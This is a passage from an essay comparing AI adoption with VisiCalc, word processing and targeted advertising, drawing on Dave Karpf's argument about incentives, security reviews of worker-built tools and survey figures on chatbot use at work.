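Many people may also have no particular program in mind. Evans argues that accountants immediately saw how VisiCalc would be useful to them, but a lawyer would have suggested showing it to the bookkeeper. Most workers have to notice that they keep repeating a task before they can think of automating it, and he doubts that many will. Malo and colleagues cite research that found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. Those applications were for the public, and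 a private tool can be worthwhile with only one user. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge the benefit by the number of programs people build.

If a firm tries to control the risks by requiring a security review of every tool before anyone else can use it, finished programs could pile up awaiting review, as contracts do when they all have to go through one senior lawyer. Reviewing only the tools that handle sensitive data or have other users would shorten the wait.

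### Word processing or targeted advertising?

Steven Levy, who had written about spreadsheets in 1984, saw similarities to VisiCalc in ChatGPT's early growth. The media scholar Dave Karpf disagreed in *Are large language models on the trajectory of word processing*. He wrote that Microsoft Word for Windows sometimes crashed and erased people's work in 1992, but users could expect Microsoft to fix this because a more reliable program would sell better. A reader who had worked on VisiCalc replied that it had been reliable from the start.

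Karpf thought AI might have more in common with targeted advertising, which has remained inaccurate despite decades of investment. About once a month, for example, Amazon emails him a suggestion to buy a book he wrote. He argued that such errors persist because money goes to the companies that pitch executives most persuasively, whether or not their products work. He did not expect language models' errors to disappear within five years, though he hoped to be wrong.

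AI has since improved much faster than that comparison suggests. *November Inflection* treats the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 as a key moment, and quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand around then after almost four decades of programming. AI can now complete many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from almost none in October 2025.

More people use AI at work too. Karpf was responding to a February 2024 survey in which 20% of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for work. Two years later, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reported that 38% used chatbots for tasks at work, though its question covered all chatbots. Karpf objected that the 2024 figure did not show whether people kept using ChatGPT. Many users of coding agents do keep using them, since Anthropic reports that the average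 Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with it.

Karpf's argument about incentives may still apply to documents. People who use AI to build a tool for themselves find out whether the tool works and can switch to a better AI product if it doesn't, so AI companies have good reason to correct their products' faults. An employer that buys AI for writing reports may see only how often its staff use it, and the colleagues who fix those reports have no say in the purchase.
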